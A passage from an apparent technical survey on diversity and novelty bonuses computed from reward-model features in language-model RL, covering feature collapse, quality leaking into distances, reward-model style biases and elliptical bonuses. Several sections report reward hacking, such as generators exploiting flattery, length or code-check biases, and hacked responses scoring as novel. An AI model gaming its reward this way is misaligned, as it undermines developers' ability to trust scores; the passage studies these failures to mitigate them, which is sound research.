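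Andriopoulos and colleagues tested six datasets. Three came from simulated robots, where the network had to copy an expert's movements. Two were versions of a driving dataset, and one consisted of face photographs labelled with age. Both measures approached zero on all six, including the two with a single target (the age dataset and one of the driving datasets).

In the simplified mathematical model, the vectors for a single target variable collapse completely onto a line. An example's position on the line is proportional to the difference between its target and the average target. If the target is age, two photographs of 40-year-olds would get the same vector, however different the people looked.

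The collapse disappeared in the experiments when Andriopoulos and colleagues set weight decay to zero, and returned when they raised it slightly. Their theory explains why. Without a penalty, and with the targets in a matrix $Y$, the best feature matrix $H$ can be any matrix of the form

$$H = W^{+}Y + (I-W^{+}W)Z$$

where $W$ holds the final layer's weights, $W^{+}$ is its pseudo-inverse and $Z$ is arbitrary. The first term carries the targets. The second can hold anything else about the inputs, because the final layer ignores it. Dong, Adhikari and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, prove that in the same model the second term vanishes even in the limit as the penalty shrinks towards zero. In their experiments, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and greater network depth could also cause collapse, with little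 or no weight decay. Turning weight decay off may therefore not be enough to protect the features.

Reading the features from a slightly earlier layer may not help either. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found collapse in several layers below the last one, mostly near the output. They define a collapsed layer as one that "exclusively contains information about the target".

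One of their datasets has four targets, all timings of the same computation on a graphics processor. The timings rise and fall together, and the features collapsed to roughly one dimension instead of four. If the same holds for reward models, training one to predict several ratings, such as helpfulness and correctness, would preserve little extra variety when the ratings are closely correlated.

Developers might notice the problem if collapse also damaged the scores. Dong, Adhikari and colleagues report that it often did in their regression tasks. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of the features, which is the number of independent ways they vary, even if they lie on a curved surface. When this number was lower than the intrinsic dimension of the targets, prediction errors were high on both training and test data.

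But when data were scarce or the targets noisy, test error was lowest where the features and the targets had about the same intrinsic dimension. Preference labels are noisy, and a reward model predicts a single number. If the pattern carried over to reward models, tuning one for accuracy could favour features that vary in little more than one dimension.

None of these experiments used a language reward model. The robot networks in Andriopoulos and colleagues' study had three hidden layers of 256 units each and trained for between 200,000 and 1.5 million passes over small datasets. Rangamani and Unal trained their networks for between 100 and 1,000 passes and saw collapse only after the losses had levelled off. A language reward model starts from a pretrained network with billions of parameters and usually trains for only one or two passes over its comparisons. The regression results show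 a direction in which regularised training can push features, but not how far training moves a typical reward model's features in that direction.

### The log-determinant bonus under collapse

Complete collapse would make the log-determinant bonus useless. In the version that Chen and colleagues use, the bonus for $k$ responses is $\log\det(K+I)$. If all the unit vectors lie on one line through the origin, every entry of $K$ is 1 or −1, and $K$ has a single non-zero eigenvalue, equal to $k$. The bonus is therefore

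$$\log\det(K+I)=\log(1+k)$$

whatever the responses contain. For four responses it is stuck at $\log 5\approx1.61$, whereas four orthogonal vectors would earn $4\log2\approx2.77$. A constant bonus has no effect on training, because it adds the same amount to every set of responses. The Vendi score is likewise stuck at 1. Mean cosine distance can still vary, but only according to which responses fall on opposite sides of the origin, and with a linear head that depends on the sign of their scores.

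Partial collapse does nearly as much damage. The table gives the bonus for four responses when every pair has the same cosine.

| Cosine between each pair | Bonus | Share of the available range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.77 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2.47 | 74% |
| 0.9 | 1.83 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 1.63 | 2% |
| 1 | 1.61 | 0% |

A network can retain the information that distinguishes responses even when their cosines are high. For example, four responses might be represented by orthogonal unit vectors. Adding the same vector of length 3, at right angles to all four, to each of them raises the cosine between every pair from 0 to 0.9 and lowers the bonus from 2.77 to 1.83. With a linear head, this offset adds the same constant to every score, so the Bradley-Terry loss does not change. A separate classifier could still tell the four responses apart perfectly.

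*ECHO* (2026) documents a shift of this kind in language models trained directly on preference comparisons. The final hidden states moved in a direction shared by chosen and rejected responses, which the ranking loss barely penalised. The generated text could therefore collapse while the models still ranked held-out pairs accurately. Across training runs, ranking accuracy correlated negatively (−0.78) with an external judge's verdicts.

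These models were generators rather than reward models, so the result doesn't show that reward models develop the same offset. But it suggests that accurate rankings are weak evidence of healthy features in directions the loss doesn't constrain. Subtracting the average vector, estimated from many responses, would remove a shared offset but could not restore a difference that training had erased.

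### Feature collapse and model metamers

Like a reward model, a classifier may not represent distinctions that its training labels don't require. This can cause errors when developers use its features to recognise unfamiliar inputs, a task known as out-of-distribution detection. For example, a classifier trained only to separate cats from dogs may give a photograph of a fox nearly the same features as a photograph of a dog. A detector that measures distances between those features would then treat the fox as familiar. Researchers call this failure feature collapse.

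One remedy is to constrain the network to keep the features of different inputs some distance apart. This works only as well as the measure of difference between inputs. A simple measure for text would compare wording, so the constraint could force paraphrases apart without separating different plots told in similar words.

Researchers can search for differences that a network does not register by making model metamers, which are inputs that people can tell apart but that produce the same response in the network. They can start from noise and adjust it until the network's activations at a chosen layer match those for a real image or sound. All later layers then respond to both inputs in the same way, even if people find the new one unrecognisable.

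A text metamer for a reward model would be a response whose $\phi$ matches that of another response, even though readers find the two clearly different. A metamer made from noise would reveal little about ordinary diversity, because a generator seldom writes anything like it. It would be more useful to search only among fluent answers to the same prompt, preferably ones that readers rate as equally good.

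### What survives in language reward models

The main reason to expect less collapse in language reward models is that they don't learn their features from preferences alone. The pretrained network already encodes topic, setting and style, because these help it predict text. Preference training is then brief, and its loss doesn't directly act on directions orthogonal to $w$, so much of the original information could remain.

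The most direct check would be to measure the effective rank of the features, meaning the number of dimensions in which they vary substantially, before and after preference training. No one appears to have published this measurement for a language reward model. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) reports a similar measurement, but of scores instead of features. It studies a reward model that scores each possible next token during generation, and arranges the scores in a matrix with a row for each opening text and a column for each token. The matrix tended to have low rank for models trained to reduce toxicity or control sentiment, even though the architecture could represent matrices of much higher rank. Low-rank scores can still come from features that vary in many dimensions, so this result doesn't establish the rank of the features.

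Li, Fu and Guo (2026) provide more informative evidence in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*. They compared the distance between two responses' last-layer vectors with the gap between their rewards, and found correlations of 0.87, 0.86 and 0.71 for three reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. If all the vectors lay on the line of the scoring weights, the distance would be proportional to the reward gap and the correlation would be 1. The features had not collapsed completely onto this line, but the distances between them closely followed differences in reward.

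A training experiment in the same paper supports the view that the features contain more than the score. The method samples eight responses to a prompt and smooths their rewards, so that responses with nearby feature vectors get similar values. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way raised its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, from 51.5% to 57.8%. When Li, Fu and Guo based the smoothing on reward gaps instead of vectors, the results were about the same as without smoothing. If the features had collapsed completely to the score, the two versions would have worked almost identically, because the method rescales distances by their median. Shuffling the vectors among the responses made the results worse than ordinary training.

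These results show that the vectors retain useful information, but not that it includes the differences a diversity bonus needs. The experiment tested whether the vectors help to correct noisy rewards. A close link between distance and reward helps with that task, and the reward model with the weakest correlation between the two produced the smallest gains. The same link is a concern when measuring diversity, because it leaves less room for equally good answers to be far apart. Li, Fu and Guo did not compare the distances with people's judgments of how different the responses were.

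Other evidence on what survives is indirect. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compares the scores that different reward models give to the same tokens, and concludes that the models seem to inherit biases from the pretrained networks they started from. The effect of the starting network was weak, though, once the analysis controlled for each model's rank on RewardBench, a reward-model leaderboard. Inherited biases also would not show that the representation of content stayed intact.

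*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tests the features themselves, using six tasks that each cover one dimension of preference. Reward models often did poorly on several dimensions. Those that did better also tended to be more useful for training language models, so developers have a reason to preserve these features. They have no such reason to preserve features for genre or plot when neither makes an answer better.

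Preference training cannot damage the representation if developers freeze the pretrained network and fit only the scoring head, as some of the active-learning methods do. Distances between responses are then measured in the pretrained model's representation, so any differences they miss were already missing before preference training.

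## How quality leaks into the measured distance

A diversity score is too low when the representation misses differences between responses. Using the reward model's own representation can also make the score too high, because the distance between two responses then includes the difference in their rewards.

Suppose the scoring head is linear, so $r = w^\top\phi + b$. The constant $b$ cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, which leaves $r_i - r_j = w^\top(\phi_i-\phi_j)$. The part of $\phi_i-\phi_j$ that lies along $w$ therefore has length $|r_i-r_j|/\|w\|$. With $\delta_\perp$ for the part at right angles to $w$, Pythagoras' theorem gives

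$$\|\phi_i-\phi_j\|^2 = \frac{(r_i-r_j)^2}{\|w\|^2} + \|\delta_\perp\|^2$$

The first term is the quality gap, as the reward model scores it, and it counts towards diversity like any other difference. For example, suppose $\|w\|=2$, the rewards are 5 and 1, and the orthogonal part has length 1. The squared distance is $16/4+1=5$, and 4 of that comes from the quality gap. If both responses had a reward of 5 and differed by the same orthogonal part, their squared distance would be only 1. The good-bad pair therefore gets five times the diversity bonus, even though the two good responses are more useful.

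In a larger group, the average of the first term over all pairs is $2s^2/\|w\|^2$, where $s^2$ is the sample variance of the rewards. A bonus based on mean squared distance therefore rewards a generator for uneven quality. If training adds this bonus to the total reward with weight $\alpha$, the two good responses score $10+\alpha$ and the good-bad pair scores $6+5\alpha$, so the good-bad pair scores higher when $\alpha$ is above 1. The generator can also widen the gap by raising the better response's score, which strengthens the incentive to exploit the reward model.

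If differences between responses were spread evenly over 4,096 features, a common number for reward models with 8 billion parameters, the quality gap would account for about 0.02% of the squared distance on average. Li, Fu and Guo found correlations of 0.71 to 0.87 between distances and reward gaps, which suggests that the differences are far from evenly spread in real reward models.

### Quality thresholds and products

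A quality threshold removes the most direct incentive to write a bad response. *Forty Shades of Blue* sets a threshold for each prompt from the scores of five responses by the original model:

$$\tau = s_{\min} + a\,(s_{\max}-\bar s)$$

Here $s_{\min}$, $\bar s$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest, mean and highest scores, and $a$ sets how strict the threshold is. In the example, any threshold between 1 and 5 leaves the poor response without a diversity bonus.

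The paper compares this rule with a weighted sum of quality and diversity. With a diversity weight of 1, the sum increased diversity only modestly. Weights of 10 and 100 increased it much more, but performance on general tasks fell when the model was prompted for varied responses. The threshold version had the best accuracy of all the variants. These experiments measured diversity with a separate sentence encoder, so they support using a threshold but don't test whether it works when the distance itself includes differences in quality.

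With a shared representation, the good response would still be rewarded for its distance from the poor one, unless the rule also excluded failing responses from the comparison. Differences in quality between passing responses would also add to the distance. If the threshold is 4, responses with rewards of 5 and 9 both pass, and the quality gap adds 4 to their squared distance. The quality reward in *Forty Shades of Blue* levels off at high scores, so the weaker of two passing responses might lose little quality reward while gaining distance.

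Multiplying quality by diversity has a similar weakness. In a set of eight responses, for example, seven have a reward of 5 and one has a reward of 3, where $\|w\|=2$ and every pair differs by an orthogonal part of length 1. Each of the seven has an average squared distance of 8/7 from the others, which gives a product of about 5.7. The weaker response has a squared distance of 2 from every other response, half of it due to its lower reward, so its product is 6. If the distances excluded the reward gap, the products would be 5 and 3. GX-Chen and colleagues showed that a product can favour a worse generator even when the distances are sound.

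*Creative Priming* (2026), a method for training creative writing, includes an option that converts the reward into a number between 0 and 1 before multiplying:

$$Q_i=\sigma\Big(\frac{r_i-T}{\tau}\Big)$$

$T$ is the quality threshold, and $\tau$ controls how sharply $Q_i$ rises around it. With $T=4$ and $\tau=0.5$, rewards of 5 and 3 become 0.88 and 0.12, so the weaker response ends up well below the stronger one. But if the seven responses have a reward of 9 and the eighth has 7, all the quality factors are close to 1, and the eighth receives about 1.7 times as much as each of the others.

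Any threshold also depends on how well the reward model recognises good responses. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) examined responses with rewards above 0.85 and found that the scores of genuine responses and exploits of the reward model overlapped heavily. These responses included 32 genuine ones and 74 exploits in a test of flattery, 10 and 109 in a test of length bias, and 2 and 303 in a test of gaming code checks. The two kinds separated clearly along another direction in the reward model's features. A threshold on the score would let both through, and a bonus computed from those features would then count the separation as diversity. A score that covers only part of a response protects even less, as Chen and colleagues saw when generators added irrelevant text after a correct answer.

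### Spurious differences from reward-model biases

The decomposition also gives a minimum distance for any known bias of a reward model. If a change of style changes the reward by $\Delta r$, it must move the vector by at least $|\Delta r|/\|w\|$. This difference is spurious if readers consider the two versions equivalent. A generator could therefore earn diversity credit by writing the same answer once at length and once briefly. Because the reward gap is squared, this holds whether the reward model favours long answers or short ones.

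Reward-model training may make this worse. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the gradient for the scoring weights has length

$$\|\nabla_w\mathcal{L}\| = (1-P)\,\|\phi(x,y_c)-\phi(x,y_r)\|$$

where $P$ is again the probability that the model gives to the annotator's choice. Two comparisons with the same prediction error can therefore produce very different updates, and the pair that is further apart has more influence. If the chosen and rejected responses differ greatly in form, that difference can shape the scoring weights more than a small but decisive mistake.

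Xie and colleagues found this pattern on RewardBench. The two responses in a pair were closest together on reasoning tasks, and these pairs produced the weakest updates, although one logical error can make an otherwise correct answer wrong. The responses in safety pairs, such as a refusal and an answer to the same harmful request, were much further apart. Giving more weight to close pairs raised reasoning accuracy by an average of about 5 percentage points across four training set-ups. The experiments show that a large distance need not mean an important difference, though they did not measure diversity.

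In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured reward-model biases with pairs of rewritten responses. For each of five features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness), they had a language model rewrite an answer to each of 100 questions to exaggerate the feature. The model then rewrote each result to undo the exaggeration, so that both versions in a pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair, and four reward models scored it.

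Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of cases. Disagreement exceeded 50% for vagueness and jargon but was about 15% for list formatting, because people often preferred lists too. The features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. Some of the bias may come from the training data. When only one response in a pair used list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. Further training on pairs in which the exaggerated version was marked as worse reduced disagreement to 32.5%.

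Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them recent and strong.

| Bias | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Compare an incorrect maths answer with a short or a long correct one | An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them |
| Hedging | Add "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average |
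| Position | Move the correct answer within a list of options | Results varied by 2% to 28% between positions |
| Agreement with the user | Have the user suggest a wrong answer to a question the model can judge correctly | The models favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases |
| Model style | Correlate reward with how typical a response is of each of ten language models | Correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, with some between 0.2 and 0.4 |

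The hedging test most closely resembles the problem with a diversity bonus. Both versions give the same answer, but the opening phrase changes the score, so it must also change the vector. In the length test, the correct answers averaged 171 words in the short version and 477 in the long one. The newer models seem to penalize length because of attempts to remove the older preference for it, and the penalty would create distance just as effectively as the preference.

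Neither study measured distances between the vectors or asked people whether the paired responses counted as different, so the results show which changes of style are likely to earn spurious credit, but not how much they would earn. Developers could check their own reward model by correlating distances with simple measures of style, such as the length in characters and number of paragraph breaks used in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026).

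### Similarity, preference and layer depth

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how similarity between hidden states relates to preference. Its method, R2M, feeds a generator's hidden states into the reward model during training, so the hidden states measured are those of the generator, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. A separate Skywork reward model supplied the scores.

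They took 200 responses, 100 chosen by annotators and 100 rejected, and averaged each response's hidden states over its tokens at layers 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 of the 32-layer model. They computed the cosine similarity for all 19,900 pairs. Two responses with different labels were less similar on average than two with the same label, and this difference grew with depth. In a sample of 300 pairs at layer 30, similarity also had a strong negative correlation with the size of the reward gap.

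A generator's features can therefore contain quality information even without a scoring head. This matters for methods such as *Rubric Curriculum RL*, which takes its diversity bonus from the last layer of the model being trained. However, almost all of the 19,900 pairs consisted of responses to different prompts, whereas a diversity bonus compares responses to the same prompt. The experiment also does not show that a reward model's layers follow the same pattern.

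In another measurement, Huang and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt. They sorted outputs by hand into normal responses and ones that exploited the reward model, with eight of each per prompt. The average similarity between last-layer states was 0.75 among normal responses, 0.67 among exploits and 0.45 between the two groups. With these averages, four normal responses would have a mean distance of 0.25, and two normal responses with two exploits would have about 0.46. A distance bonus would therefore be nearly twice as large for the mixed set.

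The quality gap may matter less late in training. Huang and colleagues report that by then reward models often give nearly identical scores to all the responses in a group, which would make the first term of the squared distance small. A diversity bonus that rewards uneven scores would counteract this.

### Removing the quality gap from the distance

Developers could try to reduce quality's effect on the distance by projecting out $w$, whitening the features, using cosine distance or taking features from an earlier layer. Researchers have used related techniques for other purposes, but no one appears to have published a test of these fixes on a diversity bonus computed from a reward model's features.

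The effects of the first three are easy to work out on a small example. Let $w=(2,0)$, with two good responses at $(2.5,\,0.5)$ and $(2.5,\,-0.5)$ and a poor one at $(0.5,\,-0.5)$. These points give the same rewards and squared distances as the first example. For whitening, suppose the features have variance 1 along $w$ and 0.25 at right angles to it.

| Measure | Two good responses | First good response and poor response | Ratio |
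|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Squared distance with $w$ projected out | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared distance after whitening | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Cosine distance | 0.08 | 0.45 | 5.8 |

**Projecting out $w$** replaces each vector with

$$\phi' = \phi - \frac{w^\top\phi}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

Projecting out $w$ removes the first term of the squared distance exactly, but it may leave most of the effect of style. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) estimated the directions of six concepts in the features of a Skywork reward model and measured their angles with $w$. The cosine was 0.323 for verbosity and 0.287 for formality. The square of the cosine gives the share of the squared distance that lies along $w$, so projection would remove about 10% of the squared distance due to a difference in verbosity and 8% for formality. In a second reward model, ArmoRM, no cosine was larger than 0.08, so projection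 would remove less than 1%.

The estimated directions are rough. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet both had positive cosines with $w$ in the Skywork model, so their directions may share a component unrelated to either concept.

Projecting out $w$ may also leave some information about quality. If longer answers tend to be better, for example, a length feature orthogonal to $w$ still helps to predict the reward. If $\Sigma$ is the features' covariance matrix, their covariance with the reward is $\Sigma w$, which usually points in a different direction from $w$. Whitening the features first makes the two directions coincide, so projecting out the scoring direction then removes all linear correlation with the reward. If the features have collapsed to a line, though, nothing useful is left after projection.

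Developers can also project style directions out of the features. Fein and colleagues estimated a length direction by subtracting the average vector of short correct answers from that of long ones. Removing this direction reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.611 to 0.067 in the older model. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method did not work for agreement with the user, because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses.

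These tests concerned the reward. A distance is harder to correct because it depends on every direction in which the features vary with length, including those that barely affect the score. Fein and colleagues note that some models encode the same bias along several directions.

Removing one bias can also shift a generator towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model with a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 reward points per 100 tokens. The penalties shortened the responses, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither change occurred without a penalty. If varying length no longer increases a generator's diversity bonus, the generator might vary its tone instead, although the experiment did not include such a bonus.

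*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used projected embeddings to measure diversity of style. Its style-based method did relatively better on that measure than on overall diversity.

Whitening rescales the features so that every direction has the same variance. The quality gap then contributes $(r_i-r_j)^2/\text{Var}(r)$ to the squared distance. For randomly chosen pairs of responses, this is on average $1/d$ of the total, where $d$ is the number of features. Whitening also prevents a high-variance style feature from dominating the distance.

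Whitening enlarges directions in which the features barely vary, and these may contain mostly noise. A difference of 0.02 along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 counts as much as a difference of 2 along one with a standard deviation of 1. The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate, since 4,096 features give it about 8.4 million distinct entries. Nadaf's software uses the corresponding measure, the Mahalanobis distance, to detect unusual activations after an intervention in the network, not to measure diversity.

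**Cosine distance** ignores vector length but still reflects any quality gap that changes the vectors' directions. In the table, it slightly increases the advantage of the good-bad pair. It can also make better responses look more alike. If both good responses move further along $w$ until their rewards reach 10, and their orthogonal difference stays the same, their cosine distance falls from 0.08 to 0.02. The log-determinant and Vendi scores described earlier use the same cosines, so they are affected too.

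Xie and colleagues tried cosine similarity in place of ordinary distance when weighting comparisons for reward-model training. Accuracy on reasoning was 75.4% with cosine similarity and 80.7% with ordinary distance. Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector before scoring, did not remove the differences in distance between pairs. Both tests were meant to improve reward-model training, so neither establishes which distance is best for measuring diversity.

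**An earlier layer** may contain less of the final score. Nadaf applied the scoring weights to the hidden state at each layer for about 695 pairs of responses and recorded the layer at which the reward gap first reached half its final size. This layer was about 90% of the way through the Skywork model and between 64% and 78% of the way through ArmoRM, depending on the type of comparison. A layer two-thirds of the way through Skywork would therefore come before most of the measured gap appears.

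However, this test detects quality only along the final scoring direction, and earlier layers may encode it along other directions. Nadaf also swapped activations between the preferred and rejected responses, using one pair for each type of comparison. For helpfulness in the Skywork model, changes to the first two layers affected the reward most, even though the test along the scoring direction detected little there. An earlier layer could also respond more to wording than to meaning, so using it might replace one source of spurious differences with another.

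## Novelty as uncertainty about the reward

Whitening, one possible correction for the effect of quality on distance, also links novelty to uncertainty about the reward. With a linear scoring head, the squared length of a suitably whitened vector equals the uncertainty in that output's predicted reward. This is the best argument for measuring novelty in the reward model's own features, because an output then counts as more novel when its reward is harder to predict. It is also the main danger, because a generator optimised for novelty moves towards the outputs that the reward model is most likely to score wrongly.

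### The elliptical bonus

Suppose people have rated $n$ outputs with features $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$, and a developer wants to estimate the weights of a linear head, $r=w^\top\phi$. Ridge regression, which fits the ratings while penalising large weights with strength $\lambda$, uses the matrix

$$\Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i\phi_i^\top$$

This matrix records how thoroughly the rated outputs cover each direction. If the ratings contain independent noise with variance 1, and the weights had a variance of $1/\lambda$ before any ratings came in, the remaining uncertainty about $w$ has covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$. The variance of a new output's predicted reward is then

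$$\text{Var}(w^\top\phi)=\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi$$

This quantity, called the elliptical bonus, is large in directions that earlier outputs rarely covered, so it serves as a novelty bonus. It also measures uncertainty about the reward.

For example, let $\lambda=1$ and suppose 99 rated outputs all have the unit vector along the first axis. Then $\Sigma=\text{diag}(100,1)$. Another output along the first axis scores 0.01, while one along the second axis scores 1. The standard deviations of their predicted rewards are 0.1 and 1. Rating one output along the second axis would halve the second score to 0.5.

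The bonus does not depend on the estimated weights, so a gap in quality adds little to it if earlier outputs already varied widely in quality. The ordinary squared distance, by contrast, always counts the gap in full.

The elliptical bonus is closely related to log-determinant diversity. Adding an output to $\Sigma$ raises its log-determinant by

$$\log\det(\Sigma+\phi\phi^\top)-\log\det\Sigma=\log(1+\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi)$$

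In the example, the increase is 0.01 along the first axis and 0.69 along the second. Choosing outputs one at a time by their elliptical bonus is therefore a greedy way to maximise log-determinant diversity.

Reward models usually learn from comparisons instead of ratings. A comparison gives information only about the difference between two vectors, so $\Sigma$ should then contain those differences. Shen and colleagues use a D-optimal design of this kind to choose pairs for labelling.

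### The case for using the reward model's features

Suppose the true reward is linear in $\phi$, with unknown weights. Two outputs with the same features then have the same reward whatever the weights are, and rating one is as informative as rating the other. A different encoder might place them far apart because of their wording, and a bonus based on that encoder would encourage variation that cannot affect the reward. Under this assumption, a search for high reward can ignore differences that the reward model's features do not capture.

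That is a strong assumption. A reward model's features predict the pooled choices of past annotators, so they may omit something that matters to a particular reader, such as genre in the earlier example of ghost stories and comedies.

GX-Chen and colleagues give a more general reason to want variety, which is that varied outputs are a rational response to an uncertain reward. They replace the single reward function with a distribution $\rho$ over possible ones, draw $n$ outputs from the generator $\pi$, and score the set by its best member:

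$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_n\sim\pi}\Big[\max_i R(x,y_i)\Big]$$

Suppose there is a 0.7 probability that a reader wants a ghost story and a 0.3 probability that they want a comedy, and the right genre earns a reward of 1. A generator that writes only one story should always write a ghost story, for an expected reward of 0.7. If it writes two stories independently and the reader keeps the better one, writing ghost stories 70% of the time raises the expected reward to 0.79. With four stories, the best share of ghost stories falls to about 57%. Uncertainty about the reward therefore justifies variety when someone can choose among several outputs, but not on its own.

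An output that is bad under every plausible reward function adds nothing to the maximum. As described earlier, products of reward and diversity lack this safeguard. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, in the simple case where each of $m$ equally likely reward functions accepts a different answer, the optimal generator gives all $m$ answers equally often for any $n \geq 2$.

The argument does not by itself support an elliptical bonus. GX-Chen and colleagues propose their objective as an alternative to diversity bonuses, and their experiments specify the reward functions directly instead of deriving them from learned features. But a developer could use $\Sigma$ to get the distribution they need, by drawing several weight vectors with mean $\hat w$ (the current estimate) and covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$ and treating each as a possible reward function. If two outputs differed only in well-covered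 directions, the difference between their scores would be similar under every draw, so there would be little reason to produce both.

### Representation-based exploration

In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) apply the elliptical bonus to a language model's hidden states. They average the last layer's states over all the tokens of a response and reduce the average to 512 dimensions with a random projection. Averaging over tokens was more than twice as efficient as using only the last token or the one before it.

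Their first experiments involve no training. A model writes a large pool of responses to a problem, and the method selects one at random. It then repeatedly adds the response with the highest elliptical bonus, given those already selected. An automatic checker tests the selected responses in order. The researchers count how many checks it takes to find a correct answer and compare this with the count for random selection from the same pool.

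For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the method improved this count by more than 50% on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of programming problems and the arithmetic puzzle Game of 24. With Phi-4, it was three times as efficient as random selection on the hardest Game of 24 problems. The method reduces the number of checks needed, but it doesn't save computation because the model still has to generate the whole pool.

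The gains depended on the quality of the representation and of the pool. Strong models almost always benefited, but the weakest ones stayed the same or got worse. The method also failed on a pool sampled at a temperature of 1.5, a setting that makes unlikely words more common. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that incoherent responses look novel in the hidden states without being more likely to be correct.

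They then add the bonus to reinforcement learning. For $k$ responses to the same prompt, the reward for response $i$ is

$$r^*(x,y_i)+\alpha\,\phi_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi_i$$

where $r^*$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $\Sigma$ contains all $k$ responses. With unit vectors and $\lambda=1$, eight identical responses get a bonus of 0.11 each before weighting, while eight orthogonal ones get 0.5 each. If seven are identical and one is orthogonal to them, the seven get 0.125 and the other gets 0.5. The method rebuilds $\Sigma$ for each batch, so this is a diversity bonus that ignores what the model wrote earlier in training.

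Ordinary reinforcement learning made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts, but less likely to solve it within many. The bonus removed this loss. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the model trained with the bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the ordinarily trained model did in 256. Another method, which gives extra reward to unlikely correct answers, was slightly better than the bonus up to about 64 attempts and worse after that.

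These results show that a model's own hidden states can guide a useful search. However, the hidden states came from the generator, and a reliable checker supplied the quality reward, so an incoherent response might receive the bonus but not credit for being correct. Tuyls and colleagues leave open how to encourage exploration without such a checker while limiting reward hacking.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* applies the same bonus to story writing, where no checker exists and a frozen language model judges pairs of stories instead. The bonus lowered win rates on two writing benchmarks and slightly raised the score on a third. The judge could not rule out bad but unusual stories as reliably as a checker rules out wrong answers, which may explain why the results differ from those in mathematics.

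The scaling of the bonus is another possible cause. The method standardises the bonus within each batch, which gives it the same spread whether the stories are almost identical or very different, so small, accidental differences can produce as large a bonus as large ones. The quality reward is a story's share of wins against the other seven, and its standard deviation within a group can't exceed about 0.33. The bonus has a standard deviation of 0.1 after weighting, so it varies at least 30% as much as the quality reward.

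The paper also tests a second bonus for stories that help the model predict the other stories in the group. This bonus gives little credit to idiosyncratic text. Adding it raised the two win rates by 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points, but both remained below the method's win rates with no bonus. The first bonus may have encouraged some unhelpful oddities, which could explain the improvement, but the paper does not examine the stories for them.

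### Penalising the same distance

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) subtract a similar quantity from the reward to penalise responses that lie far from those of the model before reinforcement learning. They measure distance in the latent space of InfoRM, a reward model that compresses each response into a small vector. InfoRM is trained to make this vector predict preferences while holding little other information about the response.

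With $\mu$ and $S$ for the mean and covariance of the starting model's vectors, the Mahalanobis distance of a new vector $\phi$ is

$$D_M=\sqrt{(\phi-\mu)^\top S^{-1}(\phi-\mu)}$$

and training maximises $r-\gamma D_M$. If the vectors have mean zero and $\lambda$ is negligible, $D_M^2$ is the elliptical bonus computed from the starting responses, multiplied by their number. The penalty therefore discourages the same outputs that an elliptical bonus would encourage.

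Miao and colleagues chose this penalty because hacked responses lay far from the starting responses. They trained Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets, then examined responses to prompts from 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled a response as hacked if it was excessively cautious, off target, or verbose and repetitive. These responses had much larger Mahalanobis distances than the others. The two groups overlapped heavily in straight-line distance, and cosine distance was near zero for all responses. A diversity bonus based on cosines in this space would therefore barely distinguish the hacked responses, while an elliptical bonus would favour them.

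GPT-4 also compared responses from models trained with and without the penalty, judging each pair in both orders. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses for the model trained with the penalty. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Model | Helpful | AlpacaFarm (general instructions) | Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.2 / 24.2 | 28.6 / 27.6 | 39.2 / 16.3 | 41.3 / 18.1 |
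| Llama3-8B | 25.8 / 20.8 | 25.7 / 21.8 | 43.6 / 17.9 | 42.2 / 17.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.5 / 19.4 | 30.7 / 23.5 | 42.0 / 20.3 | 45.4 / 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5 / 28.1 | 34.2 / 21.0 | 34.8 / 19.6 | 36.4 / 18.2 |

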